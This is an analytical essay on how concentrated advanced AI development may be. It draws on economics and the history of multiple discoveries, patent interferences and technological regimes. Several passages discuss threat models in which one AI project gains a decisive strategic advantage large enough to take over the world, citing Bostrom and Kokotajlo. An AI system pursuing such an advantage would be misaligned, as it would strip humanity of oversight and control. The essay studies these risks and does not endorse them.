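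Hanson expected something closer to the second case, where the first several orders of magnitude of savings come easily and further savings are much harder. He also thought copies of one person were unlikely to stay loyal enough to form a strong cartel, whereas Shulman thought a state could select and test them for loyalty. No one has been able to observe any of this, but Hanson's premises about funding and imitation fit the history of language models fairly well. Expensive attempts attracted investors before they were profitable, and news of GPT-3 and ChatGPT brought in rivals.

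### How lumpy progress is

This exchange reflects a broader disagreement about whether progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. A leader who depends on hundreds of small advances will keep losing some to leaks, but if two or three advances are decisive, one small project could find them and leave the rest of the field behind.

Hanson's main evidence is research on innovation in general, which has usually found that most of the value comes from many small improvements. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response, quotes a later version of his view, in which the world economy's doubling time has been relatively steady because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the economy. He also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is unusually lumpy. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average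 for its field and year, the distributions for most fields lie on nearly the same curve, which is close to lognormal (a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale). If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, but Hanson predicted that they would not be.

Such a curve is still very unequal. If the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top tenth of papers collects about 43 percent of all citations. But the most cited of 10,000 papers would typically collect less than half of one percent, so a team that had written only that paper would account for very little of the field. The test's weakness, as Hanson acknowledged, is that citations may reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Fields would then share the same curve even if their largest advances differed enormously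 in size.

The test would also miss small advances that are worth little until someone combines them. Physicists made many improvements before the first nuclear bomb, but the explosive yield stayed at zero until the combined improvements produced about 22 kilotons. Emulation might progress the same way. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group compared it to picking the lock on somebody else's advanced technology, where better tools produce nothing until the lock opens.

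Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some innovations are huge because of what they make possible. *Life's Story Continues* gives examples from evolution, such as DNA and specialised cells, which each opened up a large range of new designs. Yudkowsky expects much faster progress from an AI that works on improving its own methods, which evolution did not do. Hanson agreed that the possibilities an innovation opens up help to predict its impact, but he did not agree that AI would have unusually many such innovations.

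They later disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without records of human play and soon surpassed its predecessors. Yudkowsky thought the program supported his side because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

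Even a large advance gives its discoverer a lead only if others can't use it. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. It was about as large as single advances in machine learning get, and because it was public, OpenAI and many others built on it. The years since 2020 have therefore been a poor test of Yudkowsky's scenario, which requires a large advance that stays secret.

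In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson separates the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. He compares Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from different firms, with a company's choice between making a component and buying it. Companies tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main business and buy the rest. Critics such as Rohin Shah replied that in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole task tends to beat one that engineers assemble from parts. Since 2020, general models have taken over translation, programming and many other tasks that used to need separate systems, which supports the critics. This shift makes the market more like one with a single large product class, where Sutton's theory predicts few firms, but it does not mean that one team will find all the important ideas.

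AI Impacts studied lumpiness through the history of technology. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress a single advance equals. Chess programs, for instance, jumped by a little over five years' worth in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years were rare on measures that people cared about. The investigation, which was still incomplete, had verified around five. The count excludes a measure's first rise above zero, such as when someone builds the first scooter of a new brand.

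AI Impacts then asked whether AGI might be an exception. One argument is that intelligence could depend on a single simple algorithm, which would take only a step or two to find. AI Impacts replied that large discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things, so there would need to be a special reason to expect one here. It found none of the arguments convincing but called the question open.

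The finding makes a sudden leap by one developer less likely, but one can't tell from a smooth trend how many developers are producing it. Lithography machines have improved step by step for decades, and one company now makes all of the most advanced ones. Many small improvements kept inside one laboratory can add up to a long lead, even if outsiders see only steady progress.

### Lags and the speed of takeoff

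Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the lag between projects with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In past races for strategically important technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, the first project will very probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible. The concern is that one project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to take over the world.

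Projects that take off at nearly the same time may still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, one a little behind the other. When the leader passes the top and speeds downhill, the distance between them grows, even though the second cyclist may still be the same number of seconds behind. Researchers can measure the time lag between projects, but not how large a gap that lag would produce over a complete takeoff, since nobody has yet seen one.

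Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a takeoff lasting years could leave one project in control. He started from Paul Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, Kokotajlo argued, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months. Leads of that length are common today, and he did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that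 one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

The historical premise is weaker than the naval examples suggest. A German army sent back to 1910 would have needed more fuel, steel and munitions than the industry of the time could supply. In Afghanistan, the United States had a technological lead of very roughly the required size and still failed politically.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a "big mistake" elsewhere in the essay. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rivals gain 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the project needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

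Whether the leading project can keep its lead as research speeds up depends on where its progress comes from. If every project uses only its own discoveries, the leader's stock of secrets grows but its lead in time stays constant, as with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

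The correction does not rule out a decisive advantage. A reader asked whether such an advantage might depend on a lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. In that case, the speed of progress matters much less than the share of new ideas that one project finds and keeps to itself. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

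Since 2020, developers have published less about their methods, as Kokotajlo expected. They have not had to give up sales, because they can charge for access to a model without revealing how it works. This weakens Christiano's objection that a project that hoarded its technology would earn less, buy less compute and fall behind those that traded. But selling access lets rivals train on the model's outputs, and the original essay assumed that a project could avoid most such leaks for several years.

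Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. A government can tax a whole economy to pay for a secret project, so it doesn't need to sell anything. Kokotajlo answered that a company doesn't need to fight a government if it can gain control of one through lobbying and other means. No data support his 30 percent threshold, but historians of science and economists who study patents have counted how often one person or firm makes a discovery that nobody else makes.

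## Historical lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. Sociologists call such a case a *multiple* and a discovery with only one recorded discoverer a *singleton*. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They suggested that anyone who already had railways and electric motors was bound to combine them. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. If the same is true of AI, a small team that finds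 a crucial idea should expect others to find it too.

Robert Merton later examined 264 multiples from the years 1600 to 1950. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, and the remaining 11 had between six and nine.

### Merton's claim about singletons

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, singletons rather than multiples need a special explanation, and he thought the historical record contained too many singletons.

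One reason is that some discoverers never publish. The eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings in his private papers, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. If nobody had read the papers, each discovery would have been counted as a singleton. Secrecy has the same effect. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out essentially the encryption method that three researchers at MIT found independently in 1977. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, so for twenty years the public record included only the MIT discovery.

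Scientists also tend to drop a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, which leaves no second paper for a historian to find. They behave as if they expect to be beaten, and Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes them hiding early results and publishing prematurely to establish a claim. He and Elinor Barber counted more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed interest in who had an idea first, although Freud's biographer wrote that such questions bored him. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this concern for priority one of the more plausible arguments for treating singletons as multiples that somebody cut short.

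Historical lists of multiple discoveries are better evidence that scientists fear being beaten to a result than of how often it happens. In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Some 63 percent had been beaten to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent had already been beaten on their current project. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, which puts the risk at about 2.5 percent per project. Being beaten is therefore common over a career but rare on any one project.

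Merton's claim is also hard to test, because he could explain any discovery made only once as one that others would have made if someone hadn't made it first. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible." He qualified it in his 1963 paper, writing that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed.

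### Multiples as a matter of chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation in 1963. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, some apples will have several hands on them and many will have none. Multiples might arise the same way, without any discovery being inevitable.

Suppose n teams work on a problem and each has an independent chance p of solving it. The average number of successes is μ = np. When n is large and p is small, the probability of exactly k successes is close to the Poisson distribution:

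P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

The table compares Merton's list with the distribution for μ = 1 and 1,000 possible discoveries, values that fit the list's total of 264.

| Independent discoverers | Expected number of discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The large number of doublets is a problem for the idea that discoveries are inevitable. If so many capable people worked on each problem that somebody was almost certain to solve it, μ would be about 5, and discoveries with five discoverers would be twice as common as doublets. In Merton's list, doublets are thirty times as common as discoveries with five discoverers. A μ of 1 means that 37 percent of the possible discoveries are not made, at least in the period concerned.

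In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded in 1978 that historians probably miss many multiples with few discoverers, and that many potential discoveries fail entirely. A year later, he tested three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the *zeitgeist* (the idea that the intellectual climate makes a discovery ripe) and then individual genius.

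Li, Lin and Wu (2025) reject the Poisson model in *Is Science Inevitable?* because they found more large multiples than it predicts in Merton's list, in a later list of 1,434 cases by Simonton and in two modern datasets. However, a Poisson curve fits the doublets and triplets in Merton's list fairly well, and these make up 87 percent of the list. It fails in the last row of the table, where it predicts fewer than one case and Merton had eleven.

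The excess could arise because problems differ in how many people work on them, since a famous problem may have hundreds and an obscure one three. Even if discoveries happen by chance in both cases, combining problems with very different values of μ produces more large multiples than a single Poisson distribution would. An average from a historical list is therefore a poor guide to any particular discovery, including the idea that might matter most for AI.

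### Fewer teams, better teams

The model gives the usual assumption about expensive technology a precise form. The share of achieved discoveries that are multiples is

(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

With 50 teams and p = 0.1, μ is 5. There is a 0.7 percent chance that nobody succeeds and a 3.4 percent chance that exactly one team does, so about 97 percent of achieved discoveries are multiples. If the work becomes so expensive that only five such teams can afford it, μ falls to 0.5 and the share of multiples falls to about 23 percent, so most achieved discoveries are made by a single team.

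But in this second case there is a 61 percent chance that no team succeeds. Merton similarly warned governments that wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" in research. If they fund one or very few attempts at a problem, he wrote, its solution may become "anything but inevitable". He wanted to know how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. At p = 0.1, it takes 29 independent teams to reach a 95 percent chance of a solution, and 84 percent of their discoveries would be multiples. In this model, a field with enough teams to make a solution nearly certain will usually produce it more than once.

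This assumes that p stays at 0.1 when the number of teams falls, which is doubtful if the remaining teams are richer. Suppose the 50 teams merge into five groups of ten, and a group succeeds if at least one of its ten original teams would have succeeded. Each group's chance is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The table gives exact results because the Poisson formula is only rough when there are few teams or p is large.

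| Teams | Chance that any succeed | Share of achieved discoveries that are multiples | Average number of successful teams, if any succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, each with p = 0.1 | 99% | 97% | 5.0 |
| 5, each with p = 0.1 | 41% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 5 merged groups, p = 0.65 | 99% | 95% | 3.3 |
| 2 merged groups, p = 0.93 | 99% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 5 that depend on the same method, p = 0.1 | 12% | 99% | 4.0 |

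Merging barely changes the share of multiples, because the total effort is the same. But it reduces the average number of developers from five to about three, or to two if there are only two groups. High costs can therefore leave few developers without making a lone developer likely.

In the last row, the teams' successes are correlated. A certain method has a one-in-eight chance of working, and if it works, each of five teams has an 80 percent chance of succeeding with it. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each team's overall chance is still 10 percent, but almost every success is now a multiple. AI developers who buy similar chips and extend similar scaling curves may be in this position, where an approach that works for one of them will probably work for the others that can pay for it.

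The correlation can also be negative. If investors abandon a leader's rivals because it succeeds, or if the leader can buy up the scarce chips, one team's success makes another's less likely. We can't determine from the model which effect is stronger.

Lists of multiple discoveries count each discovery separately, so they also leave out how discoveries combine. Merton thought that a scientific genius was equivalent to many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. Each of the genius's findings could be a multiple even though no single rival had made them all. If an AI system required ten separate ideas, and a rival had an independent 50 percent chance of finding each one within a year, its chance of finding all ten in that year would be about one in a thousand. Multiples are good evidence that a rival can find any given idea, but weaker evidence that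 it can match a developer with many secrets.

### What the lists leave out

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton set out to find multiple discoveries, so their lists cannot show how common such discoveries are. Clancy points out that such lists prove only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody compiled them from a survey of all ideas. The two largest numbers in the Poisson table, for discoveries made only once and discoveries nobody made, come entirely from the model. Economists who have since counted patents and publications more systematically find much lower rates of duplication.

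If scientists have a 2.5 percent chance of being beaten on a project, as Hagstrom's survey suggests, they presumably have a similar chance of beating someone else who also finishes. About 5 percent of projects then have a successful rival, so μ is about 0.05, a twentieth of the value that fits Merton's list. Both figures may be right, because Merton's cases were important enough for biographers to write about, while the survey covered whatever the respondents were working on that spring. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. An AI developer working on an obvious bottleneck should therefore expect rivals, while one with a more unusual idea may have none.

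The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had treated a whole class of inventions as one. "The steamboat" covers several vessels with different engines and means of propulsion. The historian Edward Constant argued similarly in 1978 that inventors working on similar problems in steam turbines and Pelton water wheels produced diverse machines. Gustaf de Laval's small, very fast turbine suited equipment such as cream separators, while Charles Parsons's design could be enlarged to drive power stations and ships.

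In 1983, the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, which credits people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work. This excludes those who mentioned the idea in passing. Using this test, he concluded that neither Michał Kalecki nor a group of Swedish economists had independently discovered the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*.

For counting AI developers, a looser definition is often better. Two companies with equally capable models are both at the frontier even if their designs have little in common, and a regulator who watches only one will miss the other's work. But the definition can't be so loose that it groups technologies with very different uses, such as a turbine for separating cream and one that could power a city in 1900.

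Multiple discoveries also appear under strict definitions. *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of several mathematical models, counts a rediscovery only if somebody found the same thing in the same way. It treats two similar models by Udny Yule and Herbert Simon as different because their mathematics differs. Even so, scientists had rediscovered almost everything in its survey at least twice.

Li and colleagues use a much looser criterion for their own set of modern breakthroughs. They start with 12,564 highly cited papers that tended to displace an earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old one. Papers that displaced the same earlier paper count as candidates for a multiple. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both reformulated Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust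 measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the index Li and colleagues use can also miss real multiples, because it can obscure both of two simultaneous papers when one cites the other.

### Followers among the discoverers

Another of Li and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to establish independence. They describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray evidence from Franklin's laboratory without her knowledge. The steamboat is a similar case. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran one in France in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who began his service on the Hudson River in 1807, had studied earlier attempts. In the terms used for AI developers, Fulton looks more like a follower than an independent developer, although a slow one, since his service began 24 years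 after Jouffroy's trial.

Communication can inflate the count of multiples, when a historian mistakes a follower for an independent discoverer, or reduce it, when people hear of a discovery and stop looking. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed an alternative to Price's model that included the second effect, so that each discovery makes a repeat less likely as the news spreads. They argued that this model fit the historical counts better than the simple Poisson model.

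Simonton replied with simulations that all started from chance. Some added communication of successes and failures, or gave different discoveries different probabilities. They all produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples, and differed mainly in how many potential discoveries nobody made. Nobody can list those missed discoveries, so we can't tell from the historical counts which mechanism is at work, including whether news of a success stops rivals.

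Multiple discoveries can also be decades apart. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the branching process, a mathematical model of how families, particles or chain reactions multiply, to Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1845–47. Francis Galton and Henry Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s, as did several others between 1922 and 1947. The process had many discoverers, but the second discovery came more than 25 years after the first. A company that had advanced AI 25 years before any other would face little criticism from competitors during that time, yet a historian could still list its discovery as a multiple. The number of discoverers is therefore a poor guide to the lag between them.

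### Cost, fields and periods

These lists do not record budgets or how many teams attempted each discovery, so they cannot directly show whether expensive discoveries have fewer discoverers than cheap ones.

Mathematicians need little more than time and paper, while steamboat builders need investors, but the lists can't show whether this difference in cost affects the rate of multiples. Merton suggested studying how the rate differs between branches of science, but calculating it requires a count of all discoveries in each field, including singletons, which the lists don't provide. Even with that count, cost would be only one of several possible explanations for a difference. Mathematics might have more multiples because more people work on the same problems, because its archives are better, or because it is easier to recognise two proofs as the same than two engines. The lists do contain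 multiples in both cheap and fairly expensive fields, so high costs don't always produce a single discoverer.

Ogburn and Thomas's cases end in 1901 and Merton's in 1950, so most of them come from a time when individuals or small groups did the work with modest equipment. The lists are therefore mainly evidence about the insight-driven route. They strongly suggest that an important idea within a small team's reach will often occur to more than one team, though the second may take decades. They provide almost no evidence about projects that cost billions, and they are too old to include recent multiples such as CRISPR gene editing.

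Even the first finding is risky to apply to the present, because communication has improved. A mathematician in 1873 could easily miss a French paper from 1845, whereas an AI researcher today may see a rival's result within hours. If Brannigan and Wanner were right that news of a discovery prevents others from repeating it, multiples should now mostly occur close together in time, unless the first team keeps its discovery secret. The growing secrecy of AI developers could therefore bring back some of the long intervals seen in the older cases.

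Later physics includes a few multiple discoveries that required expensive equipment. In November 1974, teams under Burton Richter at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and Samuel Ting at Brookhaven National Laboratory announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ, on the same day. Very few laboratories could have found it, but those that could had powerful machines and good reasons to search at similar energies, as in the example of five teams that depend on the same method. These cases were also chosen because the discoveries succeeded, so they show only that expensive multiple discoveries happen.

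The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 was organized differently. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, found the particle with separate detectors, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had approved partly so that each could check the other. Both detectors were on the same accelerator, the only one in the world powerful enough for the job. A list of multiples would record two discoverers, even though both depended on a single machine that CERN controlled.

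## Patent and publication data on how concentrated invention is

Patent and journal records cover ordinary inventions as well as famous ones, so they are a better guide than Merton's list to how often several people make the same invention. Patent records also show which firms file in each technology, so economists can compare concentration across industries and test explanations for it.

### Rival claims to the same invention

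Until March 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, whereas most other countries gave it to the first to file. When independent applicants claimed the same invention at about the same time, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) held a proceeding called an *interference* to decide who had invented it first. Three judges used laboratory notebooks and testimony to work out when each party had the idea and when they first got it to work. Officials opened these files as the rival claims came in, before anyone knew which inventions would become famous.

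Interferences were rare. *Light on simultaneous invention from US Patent Office "Interference" records* puts them at about 200 a year. The US Patent Office issued 219,614 patents in 2010, so that is very roughly one interference per thousand patents. Merz and Henry (2004), who studied gene technology, also call them relatively rare.

Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 patent interference decisions issued between 1998 and 2014. Of these, 1,301 had two parties, 24 had three, three had four and one had five. Only 2 percent had more than two parties, compared with 32 percent of the multiples on Merton's list. Under the Poisson model, the ratio of three-party to two-party cases implies an average of about 0.055 successful teams per invention, close to the 0.05 implied by Hagstrom's survey of scientists.

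These counts leave out many independent inventors. The office generally required rival applications to arrive within about three months of each other, to exclude people who had copied a published application. The counts therefore miss anyone who had the same idea two years later, or who saw the first patent and gave up. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports a broader estimate by Clancy, who tentatively puts the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade at about 8 percent. At that constant rate, half of all inventions would still have only one inventor after 83 years. However, the underlying studies disagree widely, and most patents cover minor improvements that few people are looking for.

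*Light on simultaneous invention* examined 270 patent interference files with at least one non-American party and another 101 with at least one European party. The parties were usually among the largest and most advanced firms in the world. Their research followed market demand and often had a common stimulus. Sudden insights by individuals seldom led to the simultaneous inventions. Choosing files with foreign parties may have skewed the sample towards large firms, but the finding fits Clancy's view that duplication is most common where people already know an idea will be valuable. Large AI developers working on the same bottleneck resemble these firms more than they resemble the average patent applicant.

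Ganguli and colleagues also found that the inventors in an interfering pair were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely to live in the same local area as those in control pairs. To make each control pair, they replaced one of the two inventions with another from the same technology class and about the same date. In one case, Larry Blake and a team at Allergan, both in Irvine, California, each found that an electrical discharge helped the side struts of an artificial eye lens bond to the lens. Blake had recently consulted for Allergan on a different project, and an employee testified that anyone could walk in and out of the building where the team did this work. The team had the idea in 1985 but made it work only in December 1987, four months after Blake, who won the patent.

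Blake was legally an independent inventor, and the judges found in only one of the 1,329 cases that one party had taken the whole invention from the other. But inventors who share a city or a former employer may pick up the same hints without copying anything. Some of the independent discoveries in these records might not have happened if the inventors had worked further apart.

### Major inventions and patent lawsuits

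In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed major inventions of the past two centuries, including the steam engine, the telephone and the aeroplane. Unlike Merton, he chose them for their importance, then looked at how many people had been close to the same result. He found that in the great majority of cases, several inventors had been working independently at about the same time. Where there was only one inventor, the invention often came from an accident or a failed experiment.

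One of Lemley's explanations applies directly to expensive technologies. If batteries suddenly become much cheaper and last longer, many inventors can build portable versions of plug-in devices, and they will probably do so at about the same time. Cheaper AI chips could likewise bring a capability within reach of several developers at once, provided they can all buy the chips.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's history in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011). Lemley had credited William Sawyer and Albon Man with the light bulb that Edison improved. Howells and Katznelson replied that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to one that lasted a hundred times longer and made electric lighting economic. They also denied that Glenn Curtiss had raced the Wright brothers to powered flight. The Wrights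 applied for their patent in March 1903, and the critics say Curtiss first tried to enter the field in May 1906, when he offered to sell the brothers engines. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained that the critique was full of personal attacks and wrote that its argument looked odd on closer reading.

As with the steamboat, much of this dispute is about what counts as the same invention. Edison had several predecessors if any glowing filament counts as a light bulb, but perhaps none if the bulb has to last long enough to be worth buying.

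Lawsuits provide a larger sample. Christopher Cotropia and Lemley studied how often patent holders sue people who copied them. According to Lemley's summary, between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors. The true share may be lower, because patent holders can win without showing that the defendant copied anything and so often have little reason to mention copying. The sample also includes only patents that somebody allegedly infringed, so most people who get sued may be independent inventors even if most inventions have no second inventor.

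### Papers and races between laboratories

In INSEAD Knowledge, Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD describes a way he developed to find "idea twins" among scientific papers. When later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side for the same point, they are in effect dividing the credit between them. Bikard used such citations to assemble 10,927 pairs of papers. Each pair has four measures of similarity: how often authors cite the two together, how alike their wording is, how many months apart they appeared, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Other researchers can use these measures to choose how strictly to define a twin.

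Bikard's list is far longer than Merton's and does not depend on anyone's knowledge of famous cases. Like Merton's, though, it contains only multiples, so it can't be used to estimate what share of discoveries are multiples. It also misses teams that published too late to receive any credit or never published.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a way to observe more of the teams that are beaten to a discovery in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, usually before their paper appears, and the archive keeps it confidential until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, neither can have copied it from the archive. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication usually still published, but received less recognition.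 Because a team has done most of the work by the time it deposits a structure, this is good evidence that teams close to finishing will continue after a rival publishes, but it is little evidence about teams that are only halfway through. The finding also comes from a field where two teams can agree on exactly which problem they are solving, which is rarely true of AI.

### Technological regimes

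Duplication rates don't explain why a few firms dominate invention in one industry while hundreds share it in another. *Schumpeterian patterns of innovation* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 1995) used patents from Germany, France, Britain and Italy to show that the pattern of invention differed systematically between technologies but was very similar across countries for any one technology. This suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the technology, because national policy or chance should have produced larger differences between countries.

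With Stefano Breschi, they then tested which properties of a technology matter. Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo (2000), in *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation*, define a *technological regime* by four variables:

- *opportunity*, the likelihood of innovating for a given amount of money spent on research;
- *appropriability*, how easily a firm can protect an innovation from imitators;
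- *cumulativeness*, how far new innovations build on the firm's own earlier ones;
- *the knowledge base*, which may be broad knowledge from basic science or specific knowledge from applied fields.

The theory predicts two patterns, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described them at different stages of his career. In the "widening" pattern, or Schumpeter Mark I, there are many innovators, newcomers are common and the leaders keep changing. It should occur where opportunity is high, protection is weak and past work gives a firm little advantage. In the "deepening" pattern, or Mark II, a few established firms stay in the lead. It should occur where protection is strong and knowledge is cumulative. Broad scientific knowledge should also favour established firms, because a firm needs research experience to use it.

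High opportunity gives newcomers more to find, but if a large advance is easy to protect and helps with the next one, its discoverer may pull further ahead. Frontier AI may well combine high opportunity with secrecy and cumulative knowledge. If it does, the theory does not predict that plentiful new ideas will keep the field open.

Breschi and colleagues measured the patterns using about 158,000 applications to the European Patent Office, filed from 1978 to 1991 by firms and institutions in Germany, Britain and Italy. The table gives averages across the three countries for some of the study's technology classes.

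| Technology | Share of patents held by the top four firms | Share from first-time applicants, 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 10% | 64% |
| Industrial machinery | 13% | 47% |
| Mining | 20% | 59% |
| Railways and ships | 26% | 63% |
| Vehicles | 34% | 31% |
| Electronic components | 44% | 27% |
| Organic chemicals | 49% | 11% |
| Macromolecular compounds (such as plastics) | 61% | 19% |

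Mines, railways and shipyards need a great deal of capital, yet most of the patents in these classes came from first-time applicants. This suggests that expensive industries can have many innovators. But an industry's capital needs may differ greatly from the cost of inventing something for it, since someone can invent a better railway coupling without owning a railway. In frontier AI these costs are much closer, because developers often have to test a new training method on the same expensive hardware they would use to build a product.

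The shares also have limits. They are calculated separately for each country's applicants, so four firms could account for most German applicants' patents in a technology and still have many foreign rivals. Breschi and colleagues counted the subsidiaries of a business group as separate firms, which makes concentration look lower. A "first-time applicant" could be a long-established company that had never patented in that class.

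### How well the variables predict concentration

Breschi and colleagues measured the regimes with a survey in which research managers at large European firms rated statements from 1 to 5. After matching the answers to the patents, they had 437 business units in 26 technology classes. They combined the top four firms' share, the stability of the ranking and the scarcity of newcomers into one score, which is higher for the deepening pattern.

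Most of the predictions held. Stronger protection, more cumulative knowledge and greater reliance on basic science were associated with the deepening pattern, while greater opportunity and reliance on applied science were associated with the widening one. Patents and secrecy each had the predicted effect when the researchers entered them separately in the regressions. Protection and cumulativeness were so strongly correlated that the main regressions included only one at a time.

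For the top four firms' share of patents, in percent, the estimate for Germany was

C4 = 26.4 + 1.20P − 0.34O + 0.51B − 0.41A

P is the score for protection, O for opportunity, B for basic science and A for applied science. P is the sum of four ratings, for patents and secrecy in both products and processes, so it runs from 4 to 20. Moving from the weakest protection to the strongest therefore raises the predicted share by about 19 percentage points, which is large when the average share is 32 percent. The coefficients on O and B were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

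The equation accounts for only 6 percent of the variation in the top four firms' share when it uses protection, and 4 percent when it uses cumulativeness. For the combined score, the figures are 12 and 7 percent. The fit is poor partly because two managers in the same industry may rate the same conditions differently. The 437 answers correspond to at most 73 combinations of country and technology class, and every manager in a combination has the same patent outcome. The statistical tests treat the answers as separate observations, so they probably overstate the precision of the coefficients.

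Fontana, Martinelli and Nuvolari (2021), in *Regimes reloaded!*, repeated the exercise with about 4.2 million patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) from 11 countries. They had suitable survey data only for Italy, Germany and Britain, which left 908 observations. Protection still predicted the deepening pattern after they controlled for country and period. Cumulativeness no longer had a significant effect, and opportunity now favoured established firms instead of newcomers. The four variables explained 9 percent of the variation on their own and 17 percent with country and period included.

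The two sets of results are hard to compare because the measures changed. Fontana and colleagues inferred protection from the share of innovating firms whose innovations were new to the market, and cumulativeness from how many earlier patents each patent cited. Their score also depends more on turnover than on concentration. For the United States, the top four firms' share has less than half the weight of either newcomers or stability. Of the four variables, only protection clearly had the same effect after the data and measures changed.

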